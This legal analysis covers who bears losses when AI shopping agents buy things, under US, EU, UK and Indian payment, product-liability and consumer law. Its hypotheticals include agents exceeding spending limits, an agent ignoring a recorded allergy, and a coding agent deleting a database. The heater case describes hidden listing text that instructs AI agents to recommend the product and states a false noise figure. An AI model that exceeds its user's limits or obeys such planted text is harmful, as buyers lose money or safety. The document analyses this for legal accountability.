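The Wells Fargo and JPMorgan terms apply only as far as the law allows. A bank cannot use a contract to raise a consumer's liability above the limits in Regulation E. It also cannot transfer its burden of proof to the consumer, so a customer who told Wells Fargo that her agent's access had ended should not lose her claim just because she kept no screenshot. The terms matter most when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the law itself may leave that loss with the customer. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*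 (2026).

### Credit cards and chargebacks

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, even if the cardholder takes more than two business days to report it. But use is authorised if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and apparent authority can exist even when that person exceeds a spending limit the cardholder set privately. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, an American banking lobby, calls it unclear "at best" whether letting an AI agent make purchases gives it such authority.

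A credit card is much more useful when the seller is at fault. If the laptop never arrives, or she refuses it because it is not what the seller agreed to supply, she can dispute the charge as a billing error. She must write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, whereas with a debit card the money has already left her account.

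She may also be able to use her claims against the seller as a defence against the card issuer. That right covers only what she still owes on the purchase, so if she has paid off $600 of the $900, she can withhold at most $300. She must first try to settle with the seller, and the sale must normally have taken place in her state or within 100 miles of her home. This location test is poorly suited to online shopping.

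Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard add protection through their own rules. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank takes the payment back from the seller's bank, which recovers it from the seller. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence. Chargebacks cover both debit and credit cards, and the grounds include fraud, non-delivery and goods that do not match their description. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the networks have also promised that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions.

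These rules help little when an honest seller delivered what the agent ordered. *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes an agent that misunderstands its user and buys a more expensive product. The user calls the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the seller call it valid. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the bank may also lack the evidence to judge, since it can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed.

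For the $900 laptop, the likely results under US law are as follows.

| Case | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger used the agent | She loses at most $50 if she reports promptly, and usually nothing under network rules | She loses at most $50, and usually nothing under network rules |
| The agent spent $900 instead of $600 | She may have to bear the whole $900 | She may have to bear the whole $900 |
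| The agent was misled about the memory | Regulation E gives her no refund, but a chargeback may return $900 | A billing dispute or chargeback may return $900 |

When the agent overspends, her main hope is the shop's return policy or a claim against the agent provider.

### Authorisation in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If she did not, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, if someone stole or misused her card or login. She can lose the whole amount if she was grossly negligent, and a bank may argue that giving an agent her password was gross negligence. She must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at most.

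Consent can cover future payments, so an agent does not need fresh approval for each one, but it is hard to decide what the consent covers. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, points out that permission to pay known suppliers is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. It adds that the rules do not establish which permission a customer gives when she sets up an agent. A buyer who set a limit of €600 can argue that she never consented to a €900 payment. She has a better chance if her bank or wallet recorded the limit than if she mentioned it only in a chat.

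Another refund right may help. It covers payments initiated by or through the seller, including card payments, where the payer's authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to claim. The bank could reply that the agent specified exactly €900 when it ordered, so the claim would again depend on whether the agent's act counts as hers.

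Most online payments also need *strong customer authentication*. The buyer proves who she is with two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). Her approval must be tied to the amount and the payee. This works well if she approves each purchase on her phone, but not if the agent buys while she is asleep. The agent then has to rely on exemptions, such as those for small or low-risk payments, or on an arrangement she authenticated earlier that lets the seller initiate the charge. Such arrangements usually cover one seller, so they suit a weekly grocery order better than an agent that can buy from any shop.

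Authentication also affects who bears the loss. If a bank did not require authentication and a thief used the agent, the buyer normally loses nothing unless she acted fraudulently. But neither successful authentication nor a record that someone used her card is enough on its own to prove that she consented.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to replace PSD2 with a regulation and a new directive. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. Online platforms would have to reimburse banks for some scams if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. These rules concern people who were deceived, and do not clearly cover cases where a fraudster manipulates a customer's AI agent instead. PSD2 continues to apply until the new rules take effect.

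The UK already has a broader refund scheme for bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim to victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone is tricked into sending money to a criminal. RUSI notes that the scheme's definition refers to deceiving "a consumer" and does not explain what happens if the fraudster deceives only the consumer's AI agent. Such a payment may fall outside this scheme because a person had too little part in the decision, and outside the refund rules for unauthorised payments because it counts as authorised.

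In June 2026, ChatGPT was including fake copies of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website in its answers to shopping questions, according to a scam-checking service that RUSI cites. Paying such a site by card would be much safer than paying by bank transfer, because a card buyer who receives nothing can request a chargeback.

Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is mainly concerned about agents that initiate transactions or move money, and that firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. An agent provider that needs a licence to initiate payments from bank accounts may have to compensate the bank for unauthorised payments that were the provider's fault.

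### Section 75 claims on UK credit cards

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company jointly liable for the seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract. It applies if the item's cash price is more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can claim the full price even if she put only the deposit on the card, and she does not have to pursue the seller first.

Section 75 clearly covers a £700 laptop with a quarter of the promised memory. Goods sold to consumers must match their description whoever read it, so the buyer can claim for breach of contract without arguing about whether the seller misled a person or a program. Section 75 does not help if the seller did everything right and the agent ignored her limit. If a thief used her card, the separate rules on unauthorised use apply.

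Buyers who use agents could lose this protection because the law requires a specific link between the buyer, the card company and the seller. If an agent provider charges the buyer's card and then pays the seller from its own account, the card company can argue that it financed a payment to the provider, not to the seller. A provider can reduce this risk by passing the buyer's card details, or a token that represents them, to the seller.

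### Voluntary protection and agent tokens

American Express is the first large card company to promise cover for an agent's own mistakes. It announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, but as of May its page American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still described the protection as coming "in the future". The planned terms cover purchases that deviate from the cardholder's instructions, including the full price and other reasonable charges that result. They have several conditions:

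- the card must be a US credit card issued by American Express;
- the agent must be registered and use the company's developer kit;
- the agent must send American Express the instructions that the cardholder authenticated;
- the cardholder must first try to return the product, where possible.

American Express may reject a claim if it cannot objectively verify the buyer's instruction, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of wording it cannot verify. "A laptop under $600" would therefore qualify, but "the best laptop for a student" might not. The cover fills the largest gap in the $900 example, the overspending agent, but only for buyers who give precise instructions. It is less likely to help if the agent followed the instructions and the listing was false, since the mistake was then arguably not the agent's. The buyer can still file an ordinary dispute in that case. American Express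 can also change the terms at any time.

The company also plans to give verified agents tokens in place of card numbers and let cardholders set spending controls in its app. Visa and Mastercard have launched tools for managing agent risk too, and are working with the payment company Ant International on a common way to identify agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). A token tied to one agent is less useful to a thief than a card number, and a limit enforced by the card issuer can block a $900 purchase. A token does not show whether the laptop has 32 GB of memory, and having a token does not in itself entitle the buyer to a refund.

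### The banks' warnings

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that people may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which "could be costly". It also expects agents to send some payments through new systems outside the card networks, such as stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). These systems may be cheaper for sellers but lack chargebacks, and federal payment law may not cover all of them. If an agent pays for the laptop in stablecoins to save its user $10, she could have no practical way to get her $900 back.

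In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia issued a similar warning. Their report, as described in The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), found that customers worry about agents buying the wrong thing and do not know who will help them if something goes wrong. The banks criticised agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want sellers and banks to know when an agent is involved, and more transparency about how agents make decisions.

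The banks have an interest in this because they pay many of the refunds, and the association's white paper predicts a surge in disputes. They also earn fees on card payments, which new payment systems would bypass, and some are building their own agents. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that other payment companies were already moving ahead when the six banks called for standards.

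Their warning about liability is still sound, because the exception in Regulation E could leave buyers with the loss. But banks could remove much of that uncertainty themselves by promising refunds when an agent exceeds a recorded limit, as American Express plans to do. Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and Citi have instead written terms that put the loss on the customer.

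## When the product injures someone

If a phone charger starts a fire, the buyer can use payment rules to recover the price of the charger, but not the cost of the damage. The buyer can seek compensation for the damage under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and some other businesses pay for harm from defective products. This liability is strict in the EU, the UK and most US states, meaning the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

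When a product chosen by a shopping agent injures someone, the defect may be in the product, as when a charger overheats, or in the agent. Suppose a man tells his agent that he is allergic to peanuts, and a month later it orders snack bars that contain them. He eats one and ends up in hospital. The bars were correctly labelled and safe for nearly everyone, so their maker isn't liable. If anyone is, it is the provider of the agent that ignored his allergy. Some accidents involve both kinds of defect, as when an agent buys a charger that the authorities have already recalled.

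### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor left it unclear whether software was a product. The new definition includes software, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The directive exempts free and open-source software from outside any business, but it covers products that a business supplies without charge, including AI agents.

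A company that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as the manufacturer. Under this rule, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault. If a retailer rebrands an agent built on another company's model, an injured person can sue the retailer, and can also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective.

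Dots reached the European Economic Area a week before the new rules start, so OpenAI could argue that the 1985 rules still apply. That argument will weaken once a major update changes what the agent does and makes it riskier, because under the directive's preamble, software that an update has substantially modified counts as newly marketed from the date of the update.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, and these seem the most relevant to an agent:

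- how its provider presents it;
- how people will foreseeably use it;
- its ability to keep learning after release;
- the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it;
- cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety;
- the needs of the people it is meant for.

If a provider advertises that its agent "remembers your family's allergies", people can expect a higher level of safety from it. An agent may also fall short on cybersecurity if text planted on a web page causes it to buy a recalled charger. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an injured person cannot prove a defect just by showing that a newer version would have detected the danger.

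The provider's best defence is that a recommendation is information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could make the same argument about an agent that wrongly tells someone a charger is safe to leave on overnight.

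That defence is reasonable for an agent that only gives advice, though a court could respond that the software generated the advice, whereas a newspaper only publishes it. The defence is much weaker for an agent that places the order. The allergic man is complaining about a purchase the software made with his allergy on record.

### A charger fire in Hamburg

Suppose in January 2027 a man in Hamburg asks his agent for a fast phone charger under €25 and lets it buy without his approval. The agent orders one for €19 from a seller in Shenzhen through a marketplace. The charger overheats, sets fire to the sofa and burns his hand.

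The directive gives him several possible defendants. Some of them are always liable, and others only when he cannot reach a business higher on the list:

1. The charger's manufacturer is liable wherever it is based. The Shenzhen seller counts as the manufacturer too if the charger carries its brand. The maker of a defective part is liable alongside them.
2. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also sue the company that imported the charger into the EU, or any representative there whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing.
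3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, he can sue the fulfilment service, a business that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Postal services and parcel carriers do not count.
4. If he cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU, he can ask a distributor, meaning another business that supplied the charger, to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself.
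5. The one-month rule also applies to the marketplace, but only if its presentation would lead consumers to believe that it supplies the product itself, as Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains.

A marketplace is more likely to be liable for acting as a fulfilment service than for how it presents the charger. If it stores the charger in a Polish warehouse and ships it from there, it provides all the services in the definition of a fulfilment service, even if the page clearly named the Shenzhen seller. If the seller posts the charger straight from China, there may be no fulfilment service in the EU, and the injured buyer may be left with a judgment that is hard to enforce in Shenzhen. EU safety rules already require online offers to name a responsible business in the EU. An agent could check for that name before it buys, which few people do.

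The agent's provider has no fixed place in this order. The injured person can sue the provider straight away as the agent's manufacturer if he can show that the agent was defective too. He would find it harder to treat the provider as a supplier of the charger, since recommending a product is not supplying it. The marketplace rule could apply if an agent with its own checkout counts as an online platform, which is disputed. An agent that reports "your charger arrives Thursday" without naming the seller gives its user some reason to think the provider sold it.

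His losses might look like this.

| Loss | Amount | Can he claim it under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| The charger | €19 | No, because it is the defective product itself |
| His phone | €800 | Yes |
| Sofa, carpet and repainting | €3,200 | Yes |
| A monitor he used only for work | €400 | No |
| Recovering family photos from the phone | €150 | Yes |
| Treatment and lost wages | €1,900 | Yes |
| Pain from the burn | Varies | Only as far as national law allows |

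He can therefore claim €6,050, plus whatever German law allows for pain. Januschewsky notes that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old rules. Compensation for lost data is also new, but it covers only individuals' private files. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI coding agent that deleted a company's entire database and its backups. The company could not have claimed for that loss under the directive, but a family whose agent deleted their photos might be able to.

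### What he has to prove

He must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. This should not be difficult against the businesses that supplied the charger. A court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, and a charger catching fire while charging a phone is an obvious malfunction. It also presumes a defect if the charger did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once he has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect, which here includes fire damage. He should keep the remains of the charger and the order confirmation, because the supplier may deny that this was its charger.

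The claim against the agent's provider is harder. Suppose he learns that the authorities had recalled this model in November. He can argue that people are entitled to expect an agent that buys electrical goods to check for recalls. He must then show that the missing check led to the fire, because an agent that checked would have bought a different charger. The evidence is in the provider's records of what the agent read and how the provider instructed it.

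Under the directive, if a claimant presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the provider to present the material in an understandable form. If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The claimant may also have to disclose evidence, such as his own chats with the agent.

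Even with the records, he may be unable to explain why a language model chose one charger over another. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the fire. The court must then presume that point, and the provider can try to disprove it. This is probably the most useful rule for victims of AI systems, and it worries companies. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on how courts should apply the presumptions.

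The provider cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service. It also cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming the charger's maker, because businesses liable for the same damage each owe the full amount and settle the shares among themselves. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this exception does not cover defects caused by software updates it controls or by its failure to supply safety updates.

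The provider can still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at any time while it controlled the agent. It might try this for a strange failure that no test had ever produced. The argument would not work for prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years. The victim's own fault can also reduce the award, and the allergic man would have to explain why he did not read the label.

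He has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. His right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. In practice, his home insurer will often pay first and then take over his claim, which helps him because an insurer is better placed to pursue a warehouse company in Poland.

### Why overpaying does not count

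The directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data. It covers financial loss only when that loss follows from one of these, such as wages lost while an injured hand heals. A shopper who paid €249 for a vacuum cleaner when an equally good one cost €199 has suffered pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property, and the preamble explicitly excludes this. She also can't use the rules on disclosure and proof, since they apply only to claims for damage that the directive covers.

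The limit follows from the reason manufacturers accept strict liability, which is that their products can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Contract law and the rules on misleading sales cover whether a product was worth its price. One ranking error could also cost millions of buyers a few euros each, and an agent provider could hardly insure itself against strict liability for all of it. But the limit means that Europe's most favourable rules for victims of AI do not cover the everyday financial harm a shopping agent causes, only the rarest kind of harm.

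A second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault caused what its AI system did or failed to do. It was not limited to injuries, and left each country to decide which losses qualify for compensation. It could therefore have helped an overcharged shopper more in France, where the general law of fault covers purely financial loss, than in Germany, where it mostly does not.

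The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October, the European Parliament split over whether to revive it, with Socialists and Greens in favour (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who wants AI companies to be liable in the same way as the charger's maker. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

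Neither argument fully addresses the problem. From 9 December, the maker of an AI system is liable for fires and injuries on the same terms as the maker of a charger. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, but gives an injured person no right to compensation. The withdrawn proposal would also have helped with other losses, and with claims against businesses that use an AI system carelessly but did not make it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei how difficult it is to assign responsibility among such businesses.

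### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only countries that had finished by August. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least four of the 27 member states have now finished. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft in November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

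The man in Hamburg can therefore rely on the new rules, but a victim in Madrid may have to wait until Spain implements the directive. Until then, she cannot use the directive itself against a private company, though Spanish judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. She might also have a claim against the state for any loss the delay caused her.

Countries may not set a higher or lower level of protection than the directive does, but Reed Smith found differences. Finland will not let manufacturers argue in their defence that science could not have discovered the defect, and the directive permits this exclusion. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions, which the directive may not permit.

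Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old directive and imposes strict liability for defective goods, but probably does not cover software supplied online. CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive. Once it does, a user in Belfast could bring a strict liability claim against an agent provider, while a user in Liverpool probably could not.

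### American sellers and marketplaces

Most US states apply strict liability to every business that sells a defective product, from the manufacturer to the retailer. California's Supreme Court extended it to retailers in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), after a new car's brakes failed, because the retailer may be the only business the victim can realistically sue. Many states have since passed laws that protect sellers who did not make the product, often with an exception if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the reach of the courts.

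A marketplace is liable under these rules only if it counts as a seller. Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon does, mostly because some look at its role in the sale and others at who owned the product.

| Case | State law | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolger* (2020) | California | Laptop battery that exploded; Amazon stored and shipped it | Amazon can be strictly liable |
| *Loomis* (2021) | California | Hoverboard that caught fire; the seller shipped it | Amazon can be strictly liable |
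| *Stiner* (2020) | Ohio | Caffeine powder that killed a teenager; the seller shipped it | Amazon was not a supplier |
| *McMillan* (2021) | Texas | Remote control whose battery a toddler swallowed; Amazon stored and shipped it | Amazon was not a seller |

The California court in *Bolger* reasoned that Amazon had attracted the customer, taken the payment, charged the seller fees and controlled the terms of the sale. In *McMillan*, the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon had not sold the remote control because it never held title to it. If the Hamburg fire happened in Los Angeles, the victim could probably sue the marketplace. In Houston he could sue only the company in Shenzhen, unless he could prove that the marketplace was itself careless.

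Two developments give buyers a little more protection. Since September 2021, Amazon has offered to pay valid claims of up to $1,000 for injury or damage from products sold by others on its site, though losses can exceed that amount. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, found that Amazon is a distributor of the goods it stores and ships for other sellers and must therefore help to recall them. The decision does not cover compensation, and Amazon challenged it in court.

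No court seems to have decided whether an independent agent provider can be a seller. In Texas the answer is almost certainly no, because the provider never owns the charger. Under the California reasoning, a provider faces more risk if it attracts the customer, picks the product, handles the payment and earns a fee on the sale. But it still has much less control over the seller than Amazon does, and a court might decide it isn't a seller for that reason. A provider that only recommends a charger is even less likely to count as one.

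### Whether an agent is a product in the US

A claim that the agent itself was defective is harder to make because American product liability law developed around physical objects. Courts have often treated software as a service, for which a victim must prove negligence. This has begun to change. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked at length with her 14-year-old son before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

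In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harm their social media platforms did to a young woman's mental health. She blamed features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. Kumar and colleagues regard the case as a useful model for claims about the design of AI systems, but the jury decided it under negligence, not strict liability, and the companies intend to appeal.

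The distinction between design and ideas goes back to cases about bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked wild mushrooms using an encyclopedia, ate them and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the contents of a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

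A shopping agent has features of both the mushroom book and the chart. If the complaint is that the agent called a charger safe, the provider will compare it to the book. If the complaint is that nobody connected the agent to a list of recalled products, the case is closer to the chart. Victims' lawyers will describe every failure as a design failure, and that argument will often be reasonable because the software generates its own sentences.

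Those who recommend products can also be liable for negligence. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable but let her sue it for endorsing the shoes carelessly. The magazine had presented itself as having examined the shoes and benefited commercially from doing so. A provider whose agent says "I checked, and this one is safe" is in much the same position, particularly if it earns a commission. As in Europe, strict liability covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, and buyers who have lost only money usually have to rely on the contract or on consumer law.

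Legislators may settle the question first. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced AI models, though the senators were mainly thinking of cyberattacks. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

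India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 largely avoids the question of whether an AI agent is a product or a service. Its product liability rules cover manufacturers, sellers and service providers, so an agent's provider could be liable for an injury either way. Kumar and colleagues think the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover AI, but that it gives no guidance on how to divide responsibility among the companies that supply the data, build the model and offer the service. They also report that no AI-related consumer cases have reached the Indian courts.

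The Indian rules, like the European ones, exclude economic loss, so the overcharged shopper could not use them either. They also exclude free services, so the man with the peanut allergy would probably have no product liability claim against the provider of a free agent he used in Mumbai. In Hamburg, the price of the agent would make no difference.

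## Who answers when a manipulated recommendation misleads a buyer

A buyer who overpays for a poor product but suffers no injury cannot use product liability law. She has to rely on contract law, consumer law and the general rules on negligence and fraud, which give her a different claim against each business involved in the purchase.

### The heater case

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Cologne asks her shopping agent for a quiet electric heater under €80. The agent finds one on a marketplace for €79 and displays the message "The quietest heater in your budget: 35 decibels, rated 4.7 stars." She taps "Buy and pay €79".

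The heater runs at 58 decibels, about as loud as a conversation. Its seller bought 300 five-star reviews from a broker. The seller also added text to the listing that people cannot see, with a false noise level of 35 decibels and an instruction for AI agents to recommend this heater above all others. The visible description doesn't mention noise. A comparable quiet heater cost €55.

The agent's provider earns an 8% commission (€6.32) from the seller and did not tell the buyer. The provider runs the agent on another company's model. The heater arrived in September, but the buyer first switched it on in November, long after the 14-day withdrawal period had ended.

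Suppose loud heaters of this kind sell for €40. She paid €79 for one, so she lost €39. If the agent had worked properly, she would have a quiet heater worth €55 and another €24 in her account. Compared with that total of €79, having only a €40 heater also leaves her €39 worse off.

The seller is liable in the US, the EU and the UK, but it is the business most likely to have disappeared. The agent provider is the next obvious party to pursue. A European authority could act against the provider for the false statement alone, whereas the buyer would usually have to show that the provider was careless.

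### The seller, the review broker and the marketplace

The buyer's simplest claim is that the seller delivered the wrong kind of heater. Under the EU's 2019 Sale of Goods Directive, a product must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account public statements by the seller or on its behalf. The bought reviews and the hidden noise figure are arguably such statements. She has to show that the heater is louder than she could reasonably expect, but not that the seller lied. Neither a repair nor an identical replacement would give her a quiet heater, so she can end the contract and get her €79 back.

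The seller's best defence is that the visible page promised nothing about noise. The directive also excuses a seller if a statement could not have influenced the purchase, and the seller can argue that the buyer never saw the hidden text. But the agent gave her the false figure in its two-line recommendation, as the seller intended.

American law leads to much the same result. A factual claim that forms part of the basis of a sale is a warranty, even if the seller never uses that word. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a liar is answerable for fraud to people who hear the lie second-hand if the liar had reason to expect that someone would pass it on. The only purpose of writing a noise figure for shopping agents is to have them pass it on to buyers.

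In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives her similar rights against the seller. Under rules from 2014 that survived the DMCC Act, she can also undo a purchase within 90 days if a misleading statement by the seller was a significant factor in her decision. If she keeps the heater, she can claim a discount of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on how serious the deception was. A 50% discount on the £79 heater would be £39.50.

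The buyer has no contract with the review broker, so she would have to sue it for fraud or under a consumer law that gives victims damages. She would need to prove that the reviews were fake, that this broker supplied them and that they contributed to the purchase. The broker could blame the planted text, and she may never find out who the broker is. Companies with more at stake have a better chance. In 2019 the travel site HolidayCheck won a ruling in Munich that stopped Fivestar Marketing from selling hotel reviews by people who had not stayed at the hotels.

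The marketplace's liability depends mainly on what it knew. Under the DSA, a host is not liable for what sellers post if it does not know that the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, it also must not be aware of facts that make the illegality obvious, so the buyer would look for earlier complaints about the listing. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the marketplace can lose this protection if it takes an active role, for example by promoting the heater. UK law has a similar exemption for hosts, but the CMA could still act if the marketplace did not take reasonable steps against fake reviews. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would normally defeat a claim based on the seller's words.

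The marketplace can still help the buyer identify the trader, because the DSA requires it to collect each trader's name and address and show them to buyers.

### Whose statement the recommendation is

Before the buyer can blame the agent provider, she must show that the sentence about the quietest heater counts as the provider's own statement. The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from an online small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out such refunds after travel.

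Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The ruling does not bind other courts, even in Canada.

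Regulators have taken the same position. The CMA likens an AI agent to an employee, and expects a business that buys in an agent to check that the supplier has trained it to comply with the law. In September 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson argued that existing law applies to what agents do, and that Congress should consider new laws only if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient. He said companies cannot blame AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that he mocked the idea that people should ask "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool follows someone's instruction.

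All three comparisons work best when a business uses an agent to sell its own products. Air Canada set its own refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. The heater's noise level was a fact about another company's product, and the provider may have had no reliable way to check it. Ferguson's tool followed its user's instructions, whereas this agent followed a stranger's. If an employee repeats a supplier's lie in good faith, his employer has still made the statement but may not have been careless.

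*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) classes the Air Canada case as an "errant tool" problem, in which an agent exceeds what its user wanted. Software cannot pay damages, so a court has to find a business or person behind it to hold liable.

The provider might reverse the analogy and argue that the agent's mistakes are the buyer's, since the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon case suggests that the agent acts for her. But a court can treat the order as the buyer's act towards the shop and still treat the recommendation as the provider's statement to her, because she chose to use the software but did not write the sentence about the quietest heater.

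### The claim against the agent provider

In the EU, an authority probably does not have to show that the provider was careless. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel company advertised exclusive access to certain Austrian hotels, which had promised it exclusivity but broke that promise without its knowledge. The Court of Justice held that the claim could be misleading under the UCPD even if the company had taken all due care. In a 2015 case against the telecoms company UPC, the Court added that giving one customer wrong information by mistake can be enough. An agent provider that repeats a seller's false noise figure is in a very similar position to the travel company.

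The provider has one serious objection to this, though it weakens as the agent handles more of the sale. In *RLvS* (2013), the Court refused to apply the UCPD to a newspaper publisher that had printed paid articles promoting other companies' products. An agent provider could say that it also only publishes information about products it doesn't sell. But an agent may choose a product for each buyer, take the order and earn a share of the price, and the newspaper did none of these things.

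An order to stop making false claims does not return €39 to the buyer. Since 2022 the UCPD has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation, but each state sets the conditions. Germany requires intent or negligence, and its special limitation period for such claims is only one year. The provider would argue that the seller deceived it too and that its safeguards were reasonable.

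She may do better under her contract for the agent itself. The EU's Digital Content Directive requires digital services to perform as promised and as well as consumers can reasonably expect. It can also apply when a consumer provides personal data instead of paying. She has to prove that the agent fell short, but under German contract law the provider then has to prove that it was not at fault.

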